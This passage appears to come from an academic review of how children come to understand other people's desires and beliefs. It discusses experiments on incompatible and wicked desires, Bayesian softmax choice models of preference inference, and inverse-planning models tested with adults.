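Steglich-Petersen and Michael think this pattern needs explaining. In their example, Bob sees Sally open a cookie jar. If Bob knows that Sally wants cookies, he can explain her action using his own belief that there are cookies in the jar. He doesn't have to think about her beliefs, because people in the same room usually agree about what is in it. But if Bob knows only that Sally believes there are cookies in the jar, he can't explain her action using his own desires, because his wanting cookies for himself doesn't explain why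 Sally would get some for herself. So a child who could think about other people's beliefs but not their desires would have little use for that ability.

This is a good reason to expect children to learn early that people pursue different things. It is a weaker reason to expect them to understand points of view, because Bob could explain Sally's behaviour just as well by thinking that cookies are good for Sally. Steglich-Petersen and Michael consider a Bob who thinks cookies are good, and object that adults pursue many things that children see no value in. That objection works only if "good" means good for everyone, rather than good for Sally.

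The other argument concerns what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, so a person whose belief doesn't match should change the belief, whereas a person whose desire doesn't match tries to change the world. Rakoczy and colleagues suggest that this makes desires easier to understand than beliefs. To see that Max is wrong about the chocolate, we have to set aside our normal assumption that a belief is true. We don't normally assume that a desire has been fulfilled, so we have no such assumption to set aside. Also, if two people disagree about where the chocolate is, at least one of them is wrong, but two people can want different things without either being mistaken.

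Steglich-Petersen and Michael find the appeal to direction of fit insufficient, because one could use the same facts to argue that desires are harder to understand than beliefs. If people's beliefs are usually true, a child can usually describe them by describing the world. To describe an unfulfilled desire, she has to think of something that hasn't happened. Direction of fit may still be part of the explanation, but it doesn't settle whether children should understand belief or desire first.

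### Two people in one boat

To decide between the accounts, researchers need desires that a child can't restate as facts about what is good for whom. They have mostly used pairs of desires that can't both come true and desires for something bad. If two people share a boat and want to go different ways, it seems that going left would have to be both good and bad.

In an unpublished 1991 study by Lichtermann, which Rakoczy and colleagues describe, three- and four-year-olds heard a story like this. They often said the passenger who didn't get her way was happy too, and they did about as badly on a false-belief test. That fits the teleological account, but the children may have thought the passengers were happy just to stay together.

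Rakoczy and colleagues made the disagreement more obvious. In their version, 24 children aged between three and three and a half watched two dolls quarrel over whether their boat should go to a tree or a house. The wind then blew the boat to one of those places. The children correctly said where each doll had wanted to go more than 80% of the time. Whether the dolls shared a boat or had one each made no reliable difference. The same children did very badly on the false-belief test.

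The children in the first experiment might have just repeated what each doll had said. In a second experiment, with 32 children of the same age, two players disagreed about which sticker to put in a book they shared, and the direction a marble rolled determined which one they used. The experimenter asked where each player wanted the marble to roll, which neither player had mentioned. Nineteen children answered correctly for both players when both were puppets, and 18 did when the child was one of the players. Guessing would produce about eight in each case. Only ten children passed the false-belief test, where guessing would produce 16.

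Part of that gap comes from children who had trouble following the false-belief story. Twelve of them had to hear it again before they could answer simple questions about it, and only one of them passed the false-belief test. Of the other 20 children, 13 answered the desire questions correctly and nine passed the false-belief test, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Another problem, which Harrigan, Hacquard and Lidz (2018) noticed in *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict*, is that the boat could still go on to the tree after reaching the house, so a child may not see that one doll hasn't got what it wanted. They therefore told 44 three-year-olds stories about what someone wanted at that moment. A puppet then made a comment such as "Mom wants Megan to be sitting in the grocery cart right now", and the children said whether it was right. The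 children could tell true comments from false ones, and did about as well when the desire conflicted with what was happening.

A reviewer of that paper suggested that a teleologist might say it would be good for Megan to stay in the cart, because that would please her mother, and also good for her to fetch some cereal, because that would please Megan. Both can be good even though only one can happen. The same goes for the boat, since each direction would please one of the passengers.

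This reply is consistent, but it makes the teleological account harder to test. Proft, Hoss and colleagues (2021) write in *Do children understand desires before they understand beliefs?* that both sides originally agreed that cases like the shared boat were the crucial ones.

### Games in which a rival has to lose

Teleologists now prefer to test children with competitive games, where a player has a reason to want an opponent to do badly. Priewasser, Roessler and Perner published such an experiment in 2013. As Perner and colleagues describe it, three children took turns to throw dice and collect beads, and the first to fill a stack won. They could take beads from a common supply or from another player. They gained the same number either way, so the only reason to take from another player was to hold that player back. A child who thinks only about what is good should understand why a player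 would fill a stack but not why they would empty someone else's.

Children who passed a false-belief test took beads from other players two and a half times as often as those who failed. The University of Warwick's *will to win* reports that those who failed rarely took beads from other players, even after losing beads to them.

Perhaps the younger children understood the tactic but were too polite to use it, or cared more about playing together than about winning. *Competition in Early Childhood*, a systematic review, reports that children reason better about people's different desires when they cooperate than when they compete, so competing may make this reasoning harder. Politeness is a less convincing explanation for not retaliating, although a child with little interest in winning might not retaliate either.

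Proft and colleagues tried to separate what children understand from what they are willing to do. In their experiment, 81 three-year-olds raced a puppet called Sticky across a painted river. Each player needed two blocks as stepping stones, and the first across won a sticker. In each round the players received the blocks from one of two trays. For about half of the children, one tray held a block for the child and the other a block for Sticky. For the rest, one tray held a block for the child alone and the other a block for each player. These children got a block either way, so they had a reason to prefer the tray with a single block only if they wanted Sticky to fall behind.

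Sometimes a spinning arrow picked the tray, and the experimenter asked which tray each player wanted and how each felt about the result. At other times the child picked the tray herself. The table gives average scores out of two for the 60 children who did not reliably pass the false-belief test.

| | Guessing | One tray for each player | One tray for the child, one for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said which tray each player wanted | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.81 |
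| Said how each player felt | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Picked the tray that helped only the child | 1.00 | 1.36 | 0.81 |

The children's answers in the competitive version don't show that they understood wanting a rival to fall behind. Proft and colleagues conclude that children understand desires first, because these children did better than guessing when they said which tray each player wanted, even in that version. But a child who considers only what each player receives would also do better than guessing. She will always answer correctly for Sticky, who gets a block from only one of the trays. She will have no reason to prefer either tray for herself, so she will give the "correct" answer half the time. Her average score would be 1.00, and the children scored only 0.81.

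The children's choices aren't evidence that they lacked understanding either. Proft and colleagues point out that a child who shared the blocks in the first round could still win in the second, so she gave up little by helping Sticky.

A card game in the study by Harrigan and colleagues offers some support for the view that young children understand subjective desire. The colour of a card determined whether the child, a puppet called Froggy, both of them or neither could use a stamp. A second puppet made comments such as "Froggy wants the card to be green!", and 43 three-year-olds judged whether the comments were right. When the colour allowed both players to stamp, 30 of the children said neither player wanted it, and ten said both did. Harrigan and colleagues think the 30 were playing competitively. If so, these children understood that Froggy could object to a card that let him stamp,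 just because it let the child stamp too.

The children might instead have thought that each player should want the colour that was theirs alone. The researchers also excluded ten children who couldn't learn the rules, and they gave no false-belief test, so many of the remaining children may already have understood false beliefs.

### Wanting something bad

Psychologists call a desire wicked if it is for something bad, such as hurting another child. Schünemann and colleagues describe earlier studies in which children heard about someone who wanted to push another child off a swing and succeeded. Children under four usually said the person would feel bad, while older children said she would be pleased. A teleologist would expect this because, on that view, a young child sees nothing good in the result. But the children had to work out an emotion as well as a desire, and adults might also hesitate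 to call such a person happy.

Schünemann and colleagues therefore asked about the desire itself. They tested 61 children aged 31 to 58 months with a puppet called Tom, who told the child what another puppet, Monkey, should do with things that Frog had made. Some desires were neutral, such as hanging a necklace on a stand, and others were wicked, such as tearing up a painting. Monkey couldn't see Tom and did something else, such as putting the painting on a shelf. The experimenter then asked what Tom had wanted Monkey to do.

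The table shows how many children answered correctly on every trial that counted. The younger half were up to about 41 months old.

| | Younger half | Older half |
|---|---|---|
| Wicked desires | 21 of 31 | 21 of 29 |
| Neutral desires | 14 of 30 | 18 of 29 |
| False beliefs | 6 of 31 | 22 of 30 |

In the younger half, 16 children passed on wicked desires but failed on false beliefs, and only one did the reverse. Once the researchers allowed for age, children who passed the false-belief test were no better at reporting wicked desires than those who failed it. (The paper's overall test contains a misprint, since its statistic would give a p-value of about .002 and not the .058 reported. That doesn't affect the comparison with false beliefs, where the estimated effect was far from significant.)

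These results are the best evidence against the teleological account. The younger children did better with wicked desires than with neutral ones, perhaps because tearing up a painting is more memorable, so they may just have been remembering what Tom had said. Schünemann and colleagues reply that children under four fail questions of the same form about beliefs, even when someone has just told them what the person believes. Memory for words alone therefore doesn't explain why desires are easier.

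Even so, a child could report that Tom wanted Monkey to tear the painting without understanding how anyone could find that attractive. Asking whether Tom would be pleased tests that understanding more directly, but in the earlier studies, questions about feelings were the ones that children under four got wrong.

### Evidence from older children

Perner and colleagues also relied on evidence about how older children understand beliefs when they defended the account in 2018. In one story, a mother puts sweets on a high shelf that her small daughter can't reach, and her son takes them to his room. Asked where the sweets would be if the girl had come instead, most seven- and eight-year-olds say "in the girl's room", although she couldn't have reached them. In a later version, the mother mistakes the boy for the girl, and the experimenter asks where the mother thinks the sweets are. Children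 tend to give the same wrong answer. This supports the idea that children work out false beliefs by reasoning from a supposition, but it isn't evidence of what three-year-olds understand about desires.

*Children's understanding of the subjectivity of intentions* (Blomberg, Lonquich and colleagues, 2025) tested 246 children aged four to seven. In one story, a pirate doesn't know that someone has moved a valuable coin to another island. After a storm he turns up on one of the islands, and the child has to say whether he sailed there himself or the wind blew him there. If he is on the island where the coin now is, the answer should be the wind, because he thought the coin was elsewhere. Children answered such questions reliably only from about five or six.

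Even children who can say where Max will look for his chocolate may therefore struggle to explain an action from the actor's point of view. Teleological explanations could remain common well after age four. But the pirate questions require a child to combine a desire with a false belief, so a child who struggles with them may still understand desires on their own.

### What the toy boxes can show

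Three-year-olds can often report what two people want when only one of them can get their wish, and can report a wicked desire, before they pass the false-belief test. It is less clear that they understand these desires as points of view. Among children of known age in the experiments on wicked or incompatible desires, the youngest was 31 months old, so these experiments don't show what 20-month-olds understand.

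The base-rate experiments include toddlers, but Squirrel's discs and Ma and Xu's boring toys harm nobody and create no conflict. Ma and Xu describe their two-year-olds as inferring that preferences are subjective. Their results show that children treat preferences as differing between people, which is weaker than understanding that the same outcome can seem good to one person and bad to another.

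Researchers could use base rates to test the stronger claim without anyone stating a desire aloud. A puppet could look into a box that holds mostly old newspapers and a few of Frog's drawings, take out five drawings and tear them up. Other children would see the puppet do the same with a box of mostly drawings. The experimenter would then offer a drawing and a newspaper and ask which the puppet wants next. Children who can attribute a wicked desire should choose the drawing more often if drawings were scarce in the box they saw, whereas children who can think only about what is good to bring about should have no such reason to choose it.

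## A choice model fitted to children's inferences

Toddlers treat some choices as better evidence of a liking than others, whether or not they understand desires as points of view. In 2008, Lucas and colleagues proposed a model that quantifies how much better that evidence is. In 2014, Lucas and colleagues used it to explain the change that Repacholi and Gopnik had found between 14 and 18 months. The model comes from econometrics, where researchers use it to infer what consumers value from what they buy. It describes how a person with given tastes would choose, and an observer can then use Bayes' rule to infer the tastes from the choices.

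### From tastes to choices

A utility is a number for how much a person values an option. In the model, an option's utility is the sum of the utilities of its features:

uᵢ = Σₖ βₖxᵢₖ

Here xᵢₖ is 1 if option *i* has feature *k* and 0 if it doesn't, and βₖ is the value the person puts on that feature, which is negative if she dislikes it. Someone who values frogs at 2, green things at 1 and things that squeak at −1 would give a squeaky green frog a utility of 2. Features allow a taste to carry over to new objects. For example, Lucas and colleagues predict that children who see someone choose various red objects will expect her to like other red things.

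The softmax choice rule turns utilities into probabilities:

P(*i*) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

The sum in the denominator covers every available option. The choice probabilities depend only on differences in utility between options. If one toy's utility is one unit higher than another's, the person is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it over the other, and if it is three units higher, about 20 times as likely. A strong preference therefore makes a choice likely but never certain.

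The exponential in the softmax rule can be justified by assuming that the woman always takes the toy she values most, but that things the onlooker can't see, such as a scratch on one of the frogs, raise or lower each toy's value a little. Her choices may then look slightly erratic to the onlooker even though they are consistent. If these hidden changes in value follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the softmax rule gives exactly the probability that she takes each toy.

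An onlooker doesn't know the woman's utilities, so she needs a prior. Lucas and colleagues used a normal distribution with mean zero for each feature:

βₖ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Before any choices, liking and disliking are then equally probable, and extreme tastes are rare. The variance σ² sets how strong tastes tend to be. Averaging the softmax rule over this distribution gives the mixed multinomial logit:

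P(*i*) = ∫ [exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)] p(β) dβ

In econometrics, p(β) describes how tastes vary across a population, whereas for a child watching Squirrel, it describes her uncertainty about one animal's tastes. Economists have applied the model to telephone services and refrigerators, and transport researchers still use this family of models, as in *A Stated Preference Study to Explore Market-Based Instruments to Reduce Car Usage*.

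After a series of choices c₁ to c_N, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

p(β | c₁, …, c_N) ∝ p(β) × P(c₁ | β) × … × P(c_N | β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". When we multiply the probabilities, we assume that one choice doesn't help us predict the next once we know Squirrel's tastes.

### Five discs from a box of 38 toys

For the toy boxes, Lucas and colleagues gave each kind of toy a single feature, so discs, flowers and cylinders each had one utility. They counted all 38 toys as separate options and ignored the fact that each toy removed left slightly fewer in the box.

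If Squirrel is indifferent, each toy in the box of seven discs and 31 flowers gets the same weight, and he takes a disc with probability 7/38, or 0.184. The probability of five discs is then 0.184⁵, about 0.00021.

The other Squirrel values discs three units more than flowers. Each disc has a weight of e³, about 20.1, and each flower a weight of 1. The seven discs have a total weight of about 140.6 and the 31 flowers a total of 31, so he takes a disc with probability 140.6 / (140.6 + 31), or 0.819. The probability of five discs is 0.819⁵, about 0.37, compared with 0.00021 under indifference. The five discs therefore favour this preference over indifference by about 1,700 to one.

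If the box holds 31 discs and seven flowers, an indifferent Squirrel takes a disc with probability 31/38, or 0.816, and five in a row with probability 0.36. If Squirrel prefers discs, the discs have a total weight of 31 × 20.1, or about 622.7, against seven for the flowers. He then takes a disc with probability 0.989, and five in a row with probability 0.95. Five discs in a row are therefore only about 2.6 times as likely if he prefers discs as if he is indifferent.

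| Discs in the box | Five discs if indifferent | Five discs if he prefers them by 3 | Evidence for the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 38 | 0.00021 | 0.37 | 1,700 to 1 |
| 19 of 38 | 0.031 | 0.78 | 25 to 1 |
| 31 of 38 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 38 of 38 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

Assuming a stronger liking would make little difference for the box of 31 discs. A Squirrel who always chose discs would take five with probability 1, only 2.8 times the indifferent Squirrel's 0.36.

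The odds also depend on the prior. Lucas and colleagues mostly used σ² = 2, so the difference between two independent utilities has a variance of 4, and a gap of 3 has about a third of the prior density of no gap (exp(−9/8), or 0.32). Multiplying the likelihood ratio by 0.32 gives odds of about 570 to one in favour of the gap for the box with seven discs. For the box with 31 discs, the odds are about 0.85 to one, so indifference is slightly the better guess.

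The full model allows for every possible gap, including gaps that imply dislike. Lucas and colleagues approximated the posterior by drawing a million sets of utilities from the prior and weighting each by the probability it gave to Squirrel's five choices. They then assumed that a child hands over each toy in the test with the probability that Squirrel would pick it.

### How closely the model matches the answers

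Working the posterior through with σ² = 2 gives these rates for the preschoolers' three boxes.

| Discs in the box | Model: gives the disc | Children: gave the disc |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.48 |

After the 18% box, the model also predicts that children who don't choose the disc will choose the cylinder more often than the flower. It gives the cylinder a probability of about 0.24 and the flower 0.04, because Squirrel had passed over flowers five times and nobody had seen him turn down a cylinder.

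In 2008, Lucas and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.93 between the model's predictions and children's answers, which hardly changed for variances above 1. The size of the errors they report suggests that they compared nine proportions, for three toys in each of three boxes. The proportions for each box must add up to 1, so only six of the nine can vary independently. Many other accounts in which children favour the target, and favour it more when it is scarce, would also produce a high correlation.

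Lucas and colleagues discuss the model's misfit for the 100% box, where the posterior is the same as the prior and the model therefore predicts guessing. They added one unseen option to each of Squirrel's decisions to represent whatever else he might have done. The correlation rose to 0.95, and the sum of the squared errors fell from 0.076 to 0.05.

This repair raises the predicted rate only from 0.33 to a little under 0.4, well short of 0.48. An indifferent Squirrel faced with 38 discs and one other option would still take five discs with probability 0.88, compared with 0.99 if he preferred discs by three units and 0.12 if he preferred the other option by three units. Taking five discs is therefore evidence that he doesn't dislike them much, but only very weak evidence that he likes them.

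For the same reason, the model is hard to reconcile with the toddlers' answers, which Lucas and colleagues did not fit. The toddlers inferred no preference when 31 of the 38 toys were of the kind the adult took, but taking five toys of a common kind is still good evidence against a strong dislike. With σ² = 2, the model predicts that a child choosing among three toys would hand over the target about 52% of the time, compared with 33% from guessing. A small group might not show this difference reliably, but the mismatch is worth testing.

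### Hidden toys and stronger likings

Fawcett and Markson's two-year-olds chose between hidden toys that two women with opposite tastes had recommended. To model these choices, Lucas and colleagues had to represent a child who could infer what a hidden toy was probably like. They gave the objects twelve possible features. Four could occur only in the first category, such as toys, four only in the second, such as books, and four in both. An object had each feature possible for its category with probability 0.5.

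The simulated child infers each woman's tastes from her reactions to the visible toys. If a woman calls the hidden toy her favourite, it must have the features that would please her most. If she says she doesn't like it, its utility for her must be below zero. The child then uses her own tastes to decide whether she would enjoy such a toy. Lucas and colleagues estimated those tastes from what she had played with. Agreement about toys carries over to books through the features they share, but not to a category that has no features in common with toys.

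The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the children's choices across eight proportions from the first experiment. With 30 features instead of 12, the correlation was 0.85, so the exact number of features hardly matters. The children's choices were more extreme than the predictions. Lucas and colleagues suggest this is because the fun toys had features one would expect most people to like. The model's prior is centred on zero, so it leaves out that expectation. Including it would require another parameter for generic desirability.

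The graded-preference experiment tested Lucas and colleagues' advance prediction that children would infer how strong a preference is. Under the softmax rule, many choices can make it nearly certain that Duckie prefers a toy, but only consistent choices suggest that he prefers it strongly. Children should therefore infer that he likes toy A, which he always chose over C, more than toy B, which he chose over C seven times in ten.

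The table compares the published answers from Hu and colleagues' first experiment with the model's output when the variance is again 2.

| Comparison | Model: chooses the first toy | Children: chose the first toy |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| A or the new toy D | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| B or D | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| C or D | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The model ranks the comparisons correctly, but in all three comparisons with D, the children chose the familiar toy more often than it predicts. None of these gaps is large for a sample of 31 children, but a slight bias towards familiar toys would explain all three, and might also explain the extra discs after the 100% box. In 2014, Lucas and colleagues compared the model with preliminary figures (86%, 82%, 57% and 36%), which have the same order.

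Much younger infants may not make such graded inferences. *Infants' Understanding of Preferences When Agents Make Inconsistent Choices* reports that 8.5-month-olds seemed to infer a preference when someone chose the same object three or four times in a row, but not when her choices split one to three. Under the softmax rule, three choices out of four are only weak evidence of a preference, favouring a gap of one unit over indifference by about 1.7 to one. Infants could therefore draw a tentative conclusion that a looking-time test would not detect.

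### One set of tastes or many

Lucas and colleagues compared two models of other people to explain why 14-month-olds offer crackers to someone who likes broccoli. The shared-utility model gives everyone the same utilities, while the individual-utility model draws each person's utilities independently from the same normal distribution.

The shared model doesn't distinguish between everyone happening to like crackers and crackers being the better food, and Doan and colleagues also set this distinction aside.

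A Bayesian learner compares the models by asking how probable each makes everything she has seen, averaging over all the tastes it allows:

P(data | model) = ∫ P(data | β) p(β | model) dβ

This average penalizes a flexible model. The individual model allows a second person to have any tastes, including disliking everything the first person likes, so it spreads its probability over all these cases. If people around the child mostly agree, the shared model will have put more of its probability on what actually happens. Statisticians call this penalty the Bayesian Occam's razor.

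A simpler version with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a child watches two people choose between crackers and broccoli. One takes crackers nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten. Suppose also that she begins by considering every possible rate of choosing crackers equally likely. If a person takes crackers *k* times in *n*, the probability of that particular series of choices, averaged over the possible rates, is

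*k*! (*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!

where *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. The individual model uses this formula for each person and multiplies the results. The shared model uses it once for all the choices together.

| Choices seen from each person | Favoured model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Shared | 1.4 to 1 |
| 20 | Neither | about 1 to 1 |
| 50 | Individual | 4.4 to 1 |
| 100 | Individual | 79 to 1 |

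The two people's tastes never change. After ten choices each, the difference between nine and seven could easily be noise, so a single shared taste is the safer assumption. After 100 choices each, the difference between 90 and 70 is very hard to explain as noise. Lucas and colleagues think that assuming a single taste is reasonable for most young children, because their tastes broadly resemble those of their families.

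Disagreement between people separates the two models in far fewer choices than agreement does. If two people each choose three times, one always picking the first option and the other always picking the second, the same formula favours the individual model by 8.75 to one. If they make the same choice all six times, it favours the shared model by about 2.3 to one.

In the food test, the models predict different things about the adult. The shared model pools her one choice of broccoli with everything else the child has seen, most of which the child chose herself, so the adult probably wants a cracker. In the individual model, only the adult's own choice is relevant. The learner averages the two predictions:

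P(broccoli) = P(shared | data) × P(broccoli | shared) + P(individual | data) × P(broccoli | individual)

If each food has a single feature with a variance of 2, one choice of broccoli over crackers gives a probability of about 0.70 that the adult will choose broccoli again, very close to the 69% of 18-month-olds who offered it. If the shared model instead gives broccoli a probability of 0.1, the 32% of younger infants who gave the right food in Doan and colleagues' first test would correspond to a probability of about 0.63 for the shared model. On this account, infants can give some probability to each model, which fits the gradual change in the experiments.

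### The simulated child

In the full simulation, the learner observed her own choices and those of a parent and a sibling, each made from four available foods. Lucas and colleagues chose the foods' features and the family's tastes by hand to resemble what adults and children like. They assumed that the learner saw ten times as many of her own choices as of other people's, and report that giving her direct knowledge of her own tastes leaves the overall pattern unchanged. Each curve they show averages 15 runs.

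As predicted, the learner eventually moved from offering crackers to offering broccoli. But when both models started equally probable, the probability of offering crackers rose before it fell. It rose because, after only a few choices at home, the adult's surprising behaviour in the test makes up much of the evidence, and that behaviour favours the individual model. The children's answers showed no such rise. The predictions came closer to those answers when the shared model started with a probability of 0.9.

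In the simplified example, a 0.9 prior on the shared model multiplies its odds by nine, which delays the switch to the individual model but doesn't prevent it. The shared model would still lead by about two to one after 50 choices from each person, but the individual model would lead by about nine to one after 100.

Lucas and colleagues introduced the 0.9 prior to bring the predictions closer to results they already had. For the 14-month-olds, the result to match was seven crackers out of eight offers. They also suggest treating the early rise as a new prediction, which researchers could test by following the same children over time. The simulation predicts a shift but doesn't specify how many choices a child sees in a month, so the modeller decides which points on the curve count as 14 and 18 months.

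Two further predictions don't depend on that decision. If infants are between the models, stronger evidence that an adult likes something should affect them in two ways, by suggesting both that she likes it and that people's tastes differ. Lucas and colleagues cite Ma and Xu's study, in which 16-month-olds offered the boring toy in 44% of cases after an adult had picked boring toys from a set of mostly exciting ones, but in only 9% when she had no other choice.

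The choice model also predicts that seeing more disagreement should make the change happen earlier, and Doan and colleagues tested this. During their training, two adults reacted in opposite ways to at least three toys of each kind from each of two sets. If those reactions count as three opposing choices per set, the evidence favors the individual model by about 77 to one (8.75 squared), more than enough to overturn a 0.9 prior. The choice model can therefore explain why a few minutes of training might matter, but not why the improvement appeared only the next day.

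### Assumptions that do the work

Lucas and colleagues describe the variance as essentially the only free parameter in the toy-box model, but other modelling choices matter as much. One is the assumption that each child hands over toys in proportion to how likely Squirrel is to choose them, which is why the model predicts a gradual rise in target choices. If every child instead gave Squirrel his most probable favourite, all of them would choose the disc after either the 18% or the 50% box.

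Another modelling decision is to count every toy as an option. For someone with given utilities, the softmax rule keeps the relative odds of any two options the same whatever else is available. Economists call this assumption independence from irrelevant alternatives. Each extra flower therefore lowers the probability of choosing a disc, even if it is identical to the flowers already there, and this is how the base rates enter the model. If Squirrel first decided between discs and flowers and then took any toy of that kind, a gap of three units would lead him to a disc 95% of the time whatever the mix. An indifferent Squirrel would choose discs half the time from every mixed box, and five discs would be equally strong evidence in all of them.

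The main rival that Lucas and colleagues tried has this problem. In elimination by aspects, a theory that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1972, a person picks one aspect she cares about, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats the process until one option is left. If the aspects are just "disc" and "flower", the number of each makes no difference. Lucas and colleagues found that a straightforward version could not account for many of the basic results. A version with many hidden features avoided those failures but still fitted worse than the simpler softmax model. This is a good reason to prefer the softmax model to elimination by aspects, but simple shortcuts, such as checking whether the targets are the smaller group, remain untested against it.

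The evidence is also thin. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, count only 11 different observed choices behind the predictions about children. They also distinguish two quantities that the toy boxes can't separate. One is how improbable a set of choices is when averaged over all possible tastes, which is close to Kushnir and colleagues' idea of violating random sampling. The other is how strong a liking the choices imply. Choosing five discs from a scarcer supply is both less probable and better evidence of liking, so an onlooker who tracked either quantity would rank the boxes in the same order. *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, concluded that existing data were too coarse to test such models thoroughly.

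Children's expectations about other people also don't divide neatly into the shared and individual models. Diesendruck and colleagues found preschoolers who extended a liking to other squirrels but not to bears. *Toddlers and Preschoolers Understand That Some Preferences Are More Subjective Than Others* found that two- and three-year-olds expected more agreement about food than about colours. A common version of the mixed multinomial logit can represent such cases, because it splits each person's utility into a part that everyone shares and a part of her own:

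β(person) = μ + δ(person)

If μ varies with variance τ² and δ with variance ω², the correlation between two people's tastes is

ρ = τ² / (τ² + ω²)

The shared model corresponds to ρ = 1 and the individual model to ρ = 0. A child could use a higher ρ for food than for colours, or for squirrels than for animals in general. Lucas and colleagues mention this version in their 2008 paper but set it aside because the children they modelled had only two people to think about.

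With one chooser, only the sum of μ and δ affects the choices, so how the model divides that sum between them depends entirely on the prior. After Squirrel takes five discs from the 18% box, the model's average estimate is that he prefers discs to flowers by about 3.4 units. A child with ρ = 0.5 should then expect a second squirrel to prefer discs by 1.7 units, while a child with ρ = 0 should not expect the second squirrel to prefer either toy.

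Lucas and colleagues don't claim that children follow any particular procedure, only that they solve the problem well, given their limits. Children may therefore do it by noticing non-random choices, as Kushnir and colleagues propose. The two views conflict only if children stop at a yes-or-no judgement, and the graded-preference results count against that. Those results don't show that children weigh utilities, though, because counting rejections would give the same answers.

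Hu and colleagues suggest testing whether children, like the model, take the number of observations into account. Suppose Duckie chose one toy the only time it was available and another toy 99 times out of 100. The second toy's record is much better evidence of a strong preference, and the model gives that toy the higher estimate. A child who compared only proportions, or only counted rejections, would favour the first toy.

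## Inverse planning models and their tests with adults

The choice model fitted to children's inferences treats every toy as equally easy to take and assumes that the person knows what is on offer. Everyday choices often break both assumptions. A woman may eat at the café next door because it is nearby, or walk across town to a restaurant without knowing that it closed last week. To infer her tastes from where she goes, an observer has to allow for the effort she made and what she believed.

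Psychologists model this kind of reasoning as inverse planning, which means inferring a person's goals, desires or beliefs by asking which of them would have led a roughly rational planner to act as she did. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare it to vision, in which a viewer reverses the process of computer graphics by inferring a scene from an image. An onlooker similarly reverses the process of planning by inferring a goal from actions.

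### Inferring a goal from a route

In their first experiment, 16 adults watched films of a dot, representing an alien, moving across a grid towards one of three marked places, A, B or C. A wall stood in the way, and in some films it had a gap. Each film paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each place was to be the dot's goal.

The model's planner pays a small cost for every step until it reaches its goal, so its best plan is the shortest route. It follows the softmax choice rule, so it usually takes the best step but sometimes strays. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

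P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

A dot heading for B should go through the gap in the wall, so one that goes round the wall is probably heading somewhere else. If the wall is solid, going round it is no evidence against B. As with the toy boxes, participants interpreted what the dot did in light of what it could have done instead. When the dot had gone round a wall with a gap, they rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even though its latest steps led equally well to both.

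Baker and colleagues compared several assumptions about the dot. In a second experiment, another 16 adults saw the longest version of each path and rated what the goal had been at an earlier point. The table shows the correlation between the adults' ratings and each model's predictions.

| Assumption about the dot | Goal at the pause | Goal at an earlier point |
|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
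| It has one goal but may stop somewhere on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Its goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| It wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The assumption in the last row uses only the latest step, yet it does almost as well as the best planning model. The two make the same predictions for most of the films. The evidence that people consider the whole route comes mainly from the films with a gap, where the latest step is ambiguous.

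The best model also allows the dot's goal to change, so it infers momentary goals rather than lasting preferences. To infer what someone likes, an observer needs a model in which preferences stay the same while beliefs change.

### Looking for a food truck

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) built an inverse planning model in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In one scenario, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit a campus with only two parking spots. A hungry student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it to look behind a building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Although the Mexican truck never appears, people who watch this judge that he likes Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck.

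The model's student has a utility for each truck and pays a small cost for every step. He sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and plans his route using those beliefs and his utilities. The observer then works backwards:

P(beliefs, desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

In a simplified version with invented numbers, the student values his favourite food at 7, his second choice at 4 and the other at 1, and walking to the far spot subtracts 1, as does walking back. If he likes Mexican food best and Korean second, eating at the Korean truck straight away is worth 4. If he also thinks there is an 80% chance that the Mexican truck is behind the building and a 20% chance that the Lebanese one is, going to look is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2, where the 2 is the value of coming back for Korean food. The softmax rule then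 gives a probability of 0.77 that he goes to look, and 0.88 that he comes back after finding the Lebanese truck. The last column of the table is for an onlooker who began by thinking all four cases equally likely.

| The student's tastes and beliefs | Goes to look | Comes back | Both | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican best, Korean second, 80% sure of finding Mexican | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
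| Mexican best, Korean second, 20% sure of finding Mexican | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Korean best, Mexican second, 80% sure of finding Mexican | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Lebanese best, Korean second, 80% sure of finding Lebanese | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

This inference depends largely on the assumption that walking takes effort. With these numbers, the route favours the first case over the third by about 5.7 to one. If walking took no effort, the ratio would fall to about 1.8 to one, because a student who liked Korean food best would lose nothing by walking round the building first.

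Baker and colleagues showed 16 adults many such routes and asked them to rate the student's desire for each truck and his initial belief about the far spot. In a second experiment, participants knew the walker's tastes but couldn't see the food carts, and had to infer each cart's location from his route. The researchers compared the full model with one in which the walker always knows where the trucks are, one in which walking takes no effort, and one that predicts the ratings directly from his movements. The table gives each model's correlations with people's judgments.

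| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
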